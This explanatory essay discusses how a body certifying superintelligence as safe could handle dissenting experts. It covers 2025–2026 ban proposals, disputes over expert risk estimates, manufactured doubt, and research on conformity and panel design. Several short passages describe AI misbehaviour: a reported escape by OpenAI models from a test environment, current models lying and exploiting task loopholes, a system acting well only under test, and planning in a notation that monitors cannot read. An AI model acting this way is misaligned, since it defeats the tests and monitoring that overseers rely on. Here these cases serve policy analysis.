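# How a body certifying superintelligence as safe should handle experts who dissent

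## What would be certified, and who might disagree

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would substantially outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some campaigners and legislators want to prohibit building it, and one well-known proposal would keep the prohibition in force until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. A certifying body would have to rule on whether scientists agree, but none exists yet. If governments set one up, it would collect the judgments of a panel of experts and then rule on whether superintelligence can be built safely and controllably.

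At least some qualified people will probably reject any ruling of this kind. The body may never certify anything if a few dissenters can block it, however good the evidence becomes, but if it simply outvotes them, it may one day overrule someone who has found a flaw the others missed.

### The condition set in 2025

The proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) gives its one-sentence text, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists have reached a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,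 two pioneers of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, another prominent AI scientist. In a US poll that the institute released alongside the statement, 64% of respondents said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

Voters and politicians can judge public support, but someone must also judge whether there is scientific consensus, and the statement doesn't specify who. It also doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus broad, which disciplines count, or how small a chance of disaster is small enough. The signatories evidently weren't asking for unanimity, since "broad" implies that some scientists may still object, but they gave no rule for deciding which objections the world may override.

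None of this is a fault in a one-sentence public appeal, but it means people can sign it while wanting quite different things. Russell describes it as a demand for "adequate safety measures". Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a much stricter requirement. The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that nobody could understand or control, and on that view the condition can never be met.

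The words "will be done" place the consensus before development, so the body would have to certify a project (a design, a training plan and the controls around it) rather than a finished system that examiners can test. One reason to decide this early is that a system can cause harm during testing. In July 2026, according to a legal note on Mondaq, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If a superintelligence did the same, an approval required only at release would come too late. But deciding early means that experts must judge something they cannot yet examine, which leaves them more to disagree about.

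### What later proposals provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how such a prohibition could work. MIRI is a non-profit that regards extinction as a serious risk if AI development continues on its present course. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence everywhere. The agreement would prohibit AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The halt would last until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, potentially for decades.

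An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in modifying it, so that it stays flexible. Governments would therefore hold the power, presumably including the power to end the halt. One of the two governments might remain unconvinced when scientists were nearly unanimous, or both might agree on a question that still divided scientists. Scher and colleagues also doubt that anyone could do a certifier's work at present. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

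In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department is fully staffed and has safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold in the House version as 10²⁵ operations. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI*). Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control of Congress*, adds that Congress would have to pass another law to undo the ban.

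In their one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar describe an advisory board of AI specialists that would give the department "independent scientific and technical advice". Companies would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the sponsors describe approvals for advanced AI below the prohibited level. For superintelligence, they describe only enforcement, up to supervising its destruction. Their summary does not cover what the department should do when its advisers disagree.

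The British proposal goes further in one respect. ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 as a private member's bill (one from an individual legislator, not the government). The bill would make developing, deploying or operating superintelligence a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The draft contains no procedure for lifting the prohibition, so Parliament would have to repeal or amend the law. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the work was meant to bring benefits or that they had voluntary safety arrangements. Even an excellent safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, would not by itself make the work legal.

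ControlAI's definition helps explain this. Its draft defines superintelligence as a system that "can cause serious damage" to national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would be odd to certify a system as safe when it is defined by its ability to do serious damage. A definition based on cognitive ability at least leaves open whether the system is safe.

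The British draft uses expert judgment at a lower level. Developers would have to take precautions against "material" improvements in dangerous skills such as hacking and manipulation. An improvement is material if "a person with relevant expertise" would consider it a meaningful increase on the evidence available. This works well enough if all competent experts would give the same answer, but the draft has no way to choose between experts who disagree. It also has no expert panel. The Secretary of State writes the rules and must lay the threat models and supporting evidence before Parliament, with a review at least every six months.

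None of these texts had become law by the start of December 2026. The two versions of the American bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the November elections, and unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January. Democrats won both chambers in those elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has asked her party to take up the measures on its first day in control. But the president's executive order, as The Standard notes, rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

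*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 British MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave it little chance of going much further, because private members' bills seldom pass and this one lacked government backing. Burnham has since proposed an international compact for late 2027 under which independent experts would assess how well companies manage risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

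A certifying body could use a division of labour proposed by a House of Commons committee and described in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing centre, would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the result. The scheme usefully separates two disputes that the word "safe" combines, one over how large the risk is and the other over how large a risk is tolerable, and experts have special standing only in the first.

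### How far apart the experts are

Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. Hinton puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, calls existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Bengio says he is concerned that nobody yet knows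 how to design systems that cannot do harm. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Andrew Ng, another well-known AI scientist, are on the other side of the debate. The book's website calls LeCun "outspokenly dismissive" and says that those who dismiss the danger offer little counterargument, but this is an opponent's description of their case. The estimates are also hard to compare, because some are for extinction and others for catastrophe more loosely, and only some have a deadline, so the gaps between them are not exact measures of disagreement.

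*If Anyone Builds It* argues that experts in a mature technical field do not normally disagree this much about how a machine works, so the split is evidence that the field is immature, and that it is worrying for an immature field to be producing powerful machines already. This argument has some merit, and it gives the 2025 condition a rationale, because agreement would be a sign that the science had matured. But agreement is weaker evidence of maturity than disagreement is of immaturity, since experts can also come to agree because they share an employer or a blind spot. A certifying body that took agreement as proof of maturity would have no defence against that.

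The same website advises readers to examine the arguments on both sides and not to rely on who holds which view. Hinton's estimate that the odds are above 50% is testimony. It counts as evidence because a person with his knowledge believes it, and its weight depends on how much he knows, how candid he is and whether he reached the view independently. An argument consists of reasons that someone else can check. Scher and colleagues give one. Engineers do not write an AI system's behaviour by hand; training sets billions or trillions of numerical weights. Nobody can read these weights well enough to predict what the system will do in unfamiliar situations, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Developers already fail at easier problems, since current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, and a failure with a superintelligence might be irreversible. A critic can accept the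 first steps and still deny that trouble with today's models predicts trouble with later ones. A reply to that objection would concern the models, not the speaker's standing.

An argument is equally strong whether one person or a hundred people make it, but a hundred people who repeat it add testimony. A certifying body still needs testimony, because some expert judgment rests on experience that the expert cannot fully explain. Hubinger's figure also gives an outsider some information, even without the reasoning behind it.

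### Dissent in two directions

A pro-safety verdict is a ruling that the system or project is safe enough to go ahead. A pessimist dissenter rejects that verdict because they think the danger is greater than it allows. An optimist dissenter thinks the danger is smaller than the body supposes, and may object to a refusal, to a verdict or only to the conditions attached to one. Both disagree with the body about the size of the danger. An expert who accepts the body's estimate but finds that much danger intolerable disagrees about how much is acceptable, a question the Commons committee would send to ministers.

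Either kind of dissenter may be right, so the body could make two errors. It could certify something unsafe (false certification), or refuse, delay or burden something safe (false refusal). Whether a verdict is false depends on how safe the project really is, whatever the panel believed, so even a unanimous panel can make either error. False certification could lead to extinction. False refusal does harm too. Casar himself speaks of medical breakthroughs from AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that their halt would mean giving up useful capabilities and would impose losses on industry and financial markets.

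### An invented panel of twenty

An invented example helps show how each procedure affects a verdict. Twenty experts have studied one project, and each gives a probability that it will end in catastrophe if it goes ahead. Their numbers are also invented and are not estimates of the risk from any real system.

| Expert | Position | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Seventeen members | Certify, with conditions | 0.1% each |
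| A | Do not certify; gives a specific argument against the safety case | 30% |
| B | Do not certify; no system of this kind can ever be certified | 95% |
| C | Certify; the conditions are needless | 0.001% |

A and B are pessimist dissenters, and C is an optimist. A's figure is 300 times the majority's, while C's is a hundredth of it. The other nineteen can check A's objection, and A might withdraw it if the developer answered it. B would object to any project, so no change to this one could persuade B.

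The level of support depends on what the experts are asked. Eighteen of the twenty (90%) say the project should go ahead, but only seventeen (85%) accept the verdict with its conditions. The difference is C, who agrees with the majority only about going ahead. The 2025 statement gives no way to tell whether either figure is a broad scientific consensus.

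## Deciding whose objections get a hearing

The choice of the example panel's twenty members partly determined its result. A different choice could have changed the level of agreement without anyone learning anything new about the project. If the certifying body had turned A, B and C away, the other seventeen would have agreed unanimously. If it had admitted ten more people who share B's view, only 17 of 30 (57%) would have accepted the verdict with its conditions.

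The body can keep its voting panel small and still consider objections from a much wider group, because people without a vote can submit arguments that the body must address.

### Credentials, quality or an open door

The body could hear only people with recognised credentials. This can work in a field such as medicine, but no degree or licence makes someone an expert in AI safety. Publications or experience of building large models might serve instead, but both would favour people whom the developers pay. Excluding those people would remove a conflict of interest, but the body would also lose much of the knowledge of how the systems work and some of the dissent, including that of Hubinger at Anthropic and Scholz at Google DeepMind. A credentials rule might also exclude a self-taught critic, or a security specialist from another field, who had found a real flaw.

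Alternatively, the body could judge objections without regard to who made them. This would admit a self-taught critic with a good argument but not an eminent scientist with only a hunch. But someone has to judge the quality of objections, and the obvious judges are the experts whose conclusion is under attack. If they have all missed a flaw, they may also fail to see the merit of an objection that points it out.

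An open rule lets anyone submit an objection, so it shuts nobody out. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, comes close to this when it invites outside comments on its drafts. But anyone with a language model can now write objections faster than experts can read them, so a certifying body with an open rule needs some way of sorting the objections it receives.

The body could combine the three by treating testimony and argument differently. Anyone could submit an objection, and the body would sort submissions by whether they give reasons that a stranger could check. It would ask for credentials only when an objector wanted it to trust their judgment. It would hear A's argument whoever A was, but give weight to B's unexplained figure of 95% only if B knew the field.

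### Manufactured doubt

The main worry about hearing objections from anyone is that people with money will use the process to delay a decision. *The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as deliberate misrepresentation of evidence to promote an agenda, and lists asbestos companies and opioid manufacturers among those who practised it. In the best-known case, the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies joined John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, in founding the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, so that they could amplify researchers who doubted that smoking caused disease.

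Credentials are a poor defence against dissent funded by companies. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes how Philip Morris planned regional teams of "independent" experts, overseen partly by American lawyers, to review the literature on second-hand smoke. Testing for sincerity would not help much either, because a company can look for genuine sceptics and pay for their work without needing anyone to lie.

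In the United States, a 1998 legal settlement dissolved three industry research bodies, including the successor to Hill's committee, and a 2006 verdict barred the companies from rebuilding them, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts. Both measures targeted organisations, so nobody had to decide which individual scientists deserved a hearing.

### Can anyone identify harmful dissent?

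The philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, accept that dissent usually helps science but argue that it can also impede knowledge, because scientists waste time on objections they have already answered and become afraid to state conclusions as strongly as they think right.

Their main example is the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures by Michael Mann and two colleagues. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, claimed that bad data and statistical choices had produced its shape. Biddle and Leuschner say that the critics had used the wrong version of the data and discarded a real pattern as noise. Joe Barton, a congressman, nevertheless demanded in 2005 that Mann hand over his computer code, lists of his funding sources and a history of his research. A National Academy of Sciences report later supported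 the graph, with high confidence for the past 400 years and less for earlier centuries.

Biddle and Leuschner do not condemn dissent for its motives. Scientists who want money or fame can still do good work, and it is very hard to prove what drives them. On their account, dissent from a hypothesis impedes knowledge if four conditions all hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
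2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research avoids errors that would cost producers, at the price of more errors that would harm the public.
4. The two kinds of error fall largely on different people.

Studies of bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles oestrogen, illustrate the second and third conditions. Among studies of low doses, 90% of those funded by government found a link with harm, while none of those funded by industry did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. That choice made a false alarm less likely and a missed danger more likely, and it broke a standard of toxicology.

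De Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), reply that all the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), sets out their case against these four conditions. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question childhood vaccines, oppose the financial interests of drug companies, so the third condition misses them. The dispute is also often about whether someone has broken a standard, since groups disagree about what counts as signal and what counts as noise. Miller points out that the missed cases don't strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who offered sufficient conditions, not necessary ones, but make their account much less useful.

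The vaccine objection is the more serious one for a certifying body. A pessimist dissenter, like a vaccine critic, opposes the producer. B's dissent could therefore not meet the third condition, however careless the reasoning, whereas C's might. A body that used this account to screen objections would screen only optimists. The second condition would be hard to apply to either side, because AI safety has few established standards to violate.

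Miller's proposed repair is to call dissent inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unjustly, or uses a standard of evidence outside a workable range. In one of his examples, an industry researcher fed ladybirds on genetically modified corn, and after eight days almost all of them had died. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

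This last condition is the most useful to a certifier because it applies to both sides. A developer's test that ends before trouble could appear fails it, and so does a demand for proof that no result could satisfy. The condition about unjust risks is harder to use because the two sides may disagree about which course is the risky one. In that case, Miller would follow the view more likely to rest on knowledge. To judge this, he looks for a consensus among diverse people who use terms the same way and draw on several kinds of evidence. AI experts do not yet agree even on what counts as a catastrophe.

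De Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that anyone should look for bad dissent at all. In an earlier article, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), they called targeting it "both misguided and dangerous". Michael Siegel's experience in the tobacco control movement supports them. The movement had good reason to fear manufactured doubt, but it treated Siegel, one of its own members, as a source of it. He says in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of second-hand smoke* that he had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. When he criticised inaccurate claims by anti-smoking groups, by his own account, people accused him of taking tobacco money and the manager of a policy discussion list expelled him.

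*The Fight against Doubt* favors building public trust in science over targeting dissent, so that bad dissent does less damage. Furman's review retells its example of Thabo Mbeki, the South African president, who suspected mainstream AIDS scientists of racism and turned to dissenters. The result was 330,000 avoidable deaths. The same case could support targeting dissent, since it shows how much harm a few dissenters can do once a government listens to them. Nash's *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* argues that leaving dissent alone also has dangers and that targeting it is sometimes the best option.

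A certifying body can avoid much of this dispute by deciding which objections it still has to answer rather than which dissenters are harmful. The waste that Biddle and Leuschner describe comes mostly from repetition, and once the body has answered an objection properly, it can refer anyone who repeats it to that answer. It can deal with intimidation by protecting its experts from demands like Barton's, whatever it thinks of the objection behind them.

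### The Climate Working Group

Governments can also distort a hearing by choosing only dissenters. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five critics of mainstream climate science, including McKitrick, for the Climate Working Group, which the US Department of Energy created in March 2025. In its July report, the group claimed that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed. More than 85 scientists and other experts called the report biased and full of errors in a 459-page response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

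The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to meet in public and keep open records. The group had met in secret at least 18 times. In September 2025 Judge William Young refused to issue an emergency order against the government, partly because the plaintiffs could challenge any later decision that relied on the report, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* explains. In January 2026 he ruled that the department had broken the law. He also found that releasing the group's records had remedied the injury, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

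The next month the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. It had based its proposal for the repeal partly on the report, but RealClimate's *EPA’s final* ruling on CO2* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it was not relying on the report "for any aspect of this final action", in part because of concerns that commenters had raised. The EPA's remaining argument was mainly legal.

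Young ruled on the procedure, not the climate science. A committee that meets in secret can still be right, and finding out whether this one was requires reading the scientific replies. But a judge with no training in climate science could establish that the meetings were closed, so a rule requiring openness is much easier to enforce than a rule against bad dissent. A government could appoint five people like C to get superintelligence quickly, or five like B to block it. A certifying body's founding law could forbid both by requiring open meetings and a panel with a range of views.

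### Dissenters whom no evidence could move

Some objectors would give the same answer whatever the developer did, either that no such system can be safe, which is roughly Stephen Fry's position, or that the danger is fiction. The body can ask the pessimists by what steps this project would lead to catastrophe, and the optimists what would prevent those steps. It can also ask both what result would change their minds. That result has to be one that somebody could obtain, or a campaign could coach its witnesses to ask for an impossible experiment.

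Suppose A argues that the safety case relies on tests, and that a system able to recognise a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. A has then described a mechanism. A might add that the objection would no longer hold if the developer's checks reliably caught smaller models that an outside team had secretly trained to behave this way. A would then pass on both questions, and the developer would know what work to do.

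B may well have a mechanism, for instance that a weaker mind cannot keep control of a stronger one, but B rejects every project and so fails the second question. B could still be right, just as an engineer is right to reject every design for a perpetual motion machine without studying the details. But B is objecting to having any certification procedure, so the body should hear the objection in full before it takes its first application and reopen it when someone brings a new reason. The developer of one project shouldn't have to answer it again. How much evidence B's vote provides about that project is a separate question.

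A dissenter who reaches a sweeping conclusion may still be open to changing their mind. *If Anyone Builds It* compares AI companies to physicists who grow ever larger bombs without understanding how they work. This alarming comparison rests on the lack of understanding, so it would be weaker if engineers could reliably predict what a new system would do.

C has so far offered only testimony, with no mechanism behind it. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion shows how C could do better. The essay dismisses the fear of a machine takeover as a science-fiction trope, which gives a certifier nothing to check. But it also argues that self-improvement cannot accelerate indefinitely, because virtually all real processes eventually stop improving. Researchers can look for signs of such a plateau. If AI systems kept improving their successors at a growing rate, the argument would weaken. Even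 if a plateau exists, it could come too late to prevent harm.

The seventeen should answer the same questions, since a member who would certify regardless of the test results is as immovable as B. The body should be gentler with an experienced engineer who feels uneasy but can't yet say why. That unease doesn't meet the standard for an argument, but it is still testimony from someone who knows the work, and the body can ask others to look for the cause.

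### Disclosure on both sides

Because the body cannot know experts' motives, it should ask them about their interests and publish the answers. Furman gives two examples to show why it should not exclude everyone with a financial stake. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC, had investments in alternative energy. A ban would have excluded both men along with the tobacco industry's consultants.

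In AI, the declaration should cover salaries, shares and research grants from developers. It should also cover pay from campaign groups, money from donors who expect a particular conclusion, and income from books that predict disaster or dismiss it. A pessimist at a non-profit may have as much to lose from a change of mind as an optimist at a company. If only one side has to declare, the other will look neutral even if it isn't. A public register would also have given Siegel a quick reply to his accusers.

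Declarations of interest are of little use unless the body can check them. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about the harms of smoking for decades, and the public learned of it from whistleblowers and from documents released in lawsuits. A certifying body would need the legal power to demand contracts and funding records from both developers and campaigners.

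## Keeping panel members from suppressing their doubts

A panel member who has declared every interest may still keep quiet about a doubt. Suppose four of the seventeen members in the example panel's majority privately share A's worry and would refuse to certify if asked alone, but go along with the rest in the meeting. The body then records that 17 of 20 members (85%) accept the verdict with its conditions, although only 13 (65%) really do, and readers of the record can't tell.

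The four might have different reasons. People conform when they say something they don't believe because they dislike standing out. They herd when they change their minds because they think so many able colleagues must have good grounds. *A normative theory of luck* separates the two in much the same way, as discomfort at opposing the crowd and a belief that the crowd knows more. Herding can be sensible for the individual, but the group loses whatever that person knew. A panel can also miss a danger when nobody is holding back, because a fact that only one member knows never comes up.

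### Conformity

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described an experiment in which groups of seven to nine students said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. People working alone got this wrong less than 1% of the time. All but one of the students in each group were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject answered near the end, after hearing most of the others. Across 123 subjects, 36.8% of the answers on those trials went along with the group's mistake, though about a quarter of the subjects never gave in.

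Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards. Some who yielded had decided that the group was right and they were wrong, which is herding. Others took their disagreement with the group as a sign of some defect in themselves and tried to hide the defect. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects to the usual textbook account, because about two-thirds of the answers were independent and uncertainty about an odd task may explain some of the rest.

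Subjects facing a single opponent erred 3.6% of the time and those facing three erred 31.8% of the time, but a majority of fifteen had no more effect than a majority of three. Subjects made only a quarter as many errors when one other person broke the majority's unanimity by giving the right answers. Even when that person chose a line further from the truth than the majority's, the error rate fell to 9%. If panels behave in the same way, a quiet doubter among the seventeen will find it easier to speak because A, B and C have already disagreed, even if all three are mistaken.

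In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. It fell to 25% when they paid one Swiss franc for each right answer. They also asked five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. On average, the share of subjects answering yes was 38 percentage points higher when the rest of the group had said yes than when it had said no.

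The evidence on whether paying people for accuracy reduces conformity is mixed. In an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, a $20 prize for accuracy reduced conformity on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones, although the sample was small. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* also suggests that rewarding individuals is risky. Judging a superintelligence project is hard, so paying experts for accuracy might encourage them to copy one another.

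These experiments can't show how strong the pressure on a real panel would be. Franzen and Mader's subjects were strangers, while panel members may later review each other's papers or decide on each other's job applications. Franzen and Mader leave open whether people who know each other press harder for agreement or tolerate dissent better.

### Herding

Sensible people can follow one another into an error. Suppose that a project is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that twenty experts examine it separately, each with a two-in-three chance of reaching the right answer. They then announce their views in turn. If the first two say "safe", the third should say "safe" even after privately finding danger, because two findings of safety outweigh one of danger. The same is true for everyone after that, so all twenty endorse the project on the evidence of only two.

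If the first two disagree, their reports cancel out and the third and fourth start afresh. Assuming people go by their own finding when the evidence is evenly balanced, about one panel in five herds to the wrong answer. If the same experts voted secretly before anyone spoke, they would reach a wrong majority only about 4% of the time and tie another 5%. The calculation assumes the experts err independently, which is optimistic for people who have read the same papers. Worries of this kind led the US drug regulator, the FDA, to have its outside advisers vote simultaneously instead of in turn.

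People can also conform when they give numerical estimates. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 people factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006, and let them revise their estimates over five rounds. Between rounds, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's estimates and some saw nothing. Those who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. The true value tended to end up near the edge of the narrowed range, so the spread of answers would have misled an outsider who used it as a guide.

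Other researchers dispute how general this is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the result surprising and cites a 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl, in which feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the findings as conflicting and says the effect depends on the estimates people start with. Unlike these researchers, a certifying body could not look up the true answer, so it could not tell whether experts who converged had learned something or copied each other.

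### Facts that only one member knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. Candidates B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. When every student read all the points about every candidate, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

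In another 38 groups, the experimenters divided the information among the students. Each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of its good ones. The four students together still had the complete profile, and the experimenters had warned them that their colleagues might know things they didn't. Only 18% of these groups chose A. In the groups where the information also favoured B, discussion raised the share of students who wrongly preferred B from 61% to 75%.

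Stasser and Titus explain this without assuming anyone was afraid to speak. A fact that four people know has four chances of being mentioned, compared with one chance for a fact that only one person knows. People also tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer. The seven groups that did find A all began with at least two members who favoured him.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because only someone who puts the separate pieces together can see the best option. In 2012 Lu and two colleagues combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. They found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups also spent a greater share of their discussion on what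 everyone already knew, which is a concern for a panel of twenty.

In a hidden profile on the example panel, one member might know that the developer's monitoring software cannot read a certain compressed notation, while another has seen the system use that notation but didn't think it mattered. Together, these facts mean that the system could plan something without the software detecting it. But all twenty members have read the same favourable test results and spend the day discussing those. Neither of the two has a doubt to suppress, because neither knows what the other knows.

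### Groupthink

Irving Janis, another psychologist, combined several of these pressures into one theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He studied failures of American foreign policy, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. In his account, a close-knit group comes to value agreement more than checking whether its plan will work when it is under stress, cut off from outside advice and led by someone with a known preference. Members censor themselves and take each other's silence for consent, and some of them shield the leader from bad news.

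The theory became famous, and commentators have applied it to many later disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Janis chose his main cases knowing they had ended badly, so they cannot show how often similar groups decide well. The experimental support is also weak. In a 1977 laboratory test by Matie Flowers, teams whose leader pushed a solution early proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts, but whether the team was close-knit made no difference, even though closeness is central to the theory.

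Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found in *Group composition and decision making* that closeness among group members may even help. They gave groups clues to a crime and asked them to name the culprit. Strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member held clues that the others lacked. A certifying body therefore has little reason to break up a panel because its members are friends, and more reason to worry about a domineering chair.

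### Written judgments and anonymous rounds

The easiest remedy is to have members write down their judgments privately before they discuss anything, when there is no majority or individual to follow. The form they fill in has to define the catastrophe and give a deadline, which public estimates often fail to do. Hinton's reported figure of over 50% has no deadline, whereas the 10% that he called not unreasonable on the BBC in September 2026 was for the next decade, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

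Having members write down their views before they meet does much less for hidden profiles. Stasser and Titus's students privately recorded their preferences first, but their discussions still followed the most popular initial choice. Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would fail even if every relevant fact came out, because people interpret new facts in light of the choice they have already made. Asking for a verdict too early may therefore be a mistake. The body could first ask members only for relevant facts, especially any that colleagues might not know, and circulate the full list without names. Members would then privately write down their probabilities before meeting.

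The Delphi method extends private writing over several rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed it in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire, and a coordinator sends back an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The experts may then revise their answers. Because no names are attached, a famous member's answer carries no extra weight, and members can change their minds without embarrassment.

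But anonymity doesn't remove the group's influence. Franzen and Mader describe a 1955 study by Richard Crutchfield in which people answered anonymously. Of those answering alone, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, but 58% agreed when they believed that others did. Delphi also shows people a summary of everyone else's estimates, which Lorenz and colleagues found could mislead them.

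The content of that summary therefore matters. The example panel's median (middle) estimate is 0.1%, the same as if A, B and C agreed with everyone else. If the coordinator sent back only that number, A would learn that 30% was far out of line, and the seventeen would learn nothing about A's argument. If the coordinator sent back the argument first and withheld the numbers until members had responded to it, the seventeen could check the argument and A would have less reason to back down. The coordinator should also keep the first-round estimates, so that the body can ask any member whose estimate changed a lot why it changed.

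In a small field, the other members will often guess who wrote what, so anonymity does little to protect A if A has published the argument before. It is more useful to the four silent doubters, who have published nothing similar and only need to write a different number.

### The chair, the devil's advocate and the real dissenter

If the chair speaks last, the other members can commit to a view before they know which answer the chair wants. Flowers's experiment gives some support for this practice, since the harm there came from leaders who announced their view at the start. But members may already know the chair's opinion from earlier work, and a chair who stays silent can still easily influence the outcome by choosing who speaks and drafting the verdict. The body could instead appoint a chair from outside the field who has no vote.

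Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the plan whatever they think of it. This is better than nothing. In one experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal friction. The researchers suspected that the benefit would be smaller with a stronger hidden profile.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that included a person who really held the minority view with groups in which someone was assigned to argue it as devil's advocate. Some of the groups with an advocate knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned view, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some didn't know the advocate's opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three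 kinds of advocate. Being assigned the role apparently weakened the effect, even when the advocate believed the argument and the group knew it.

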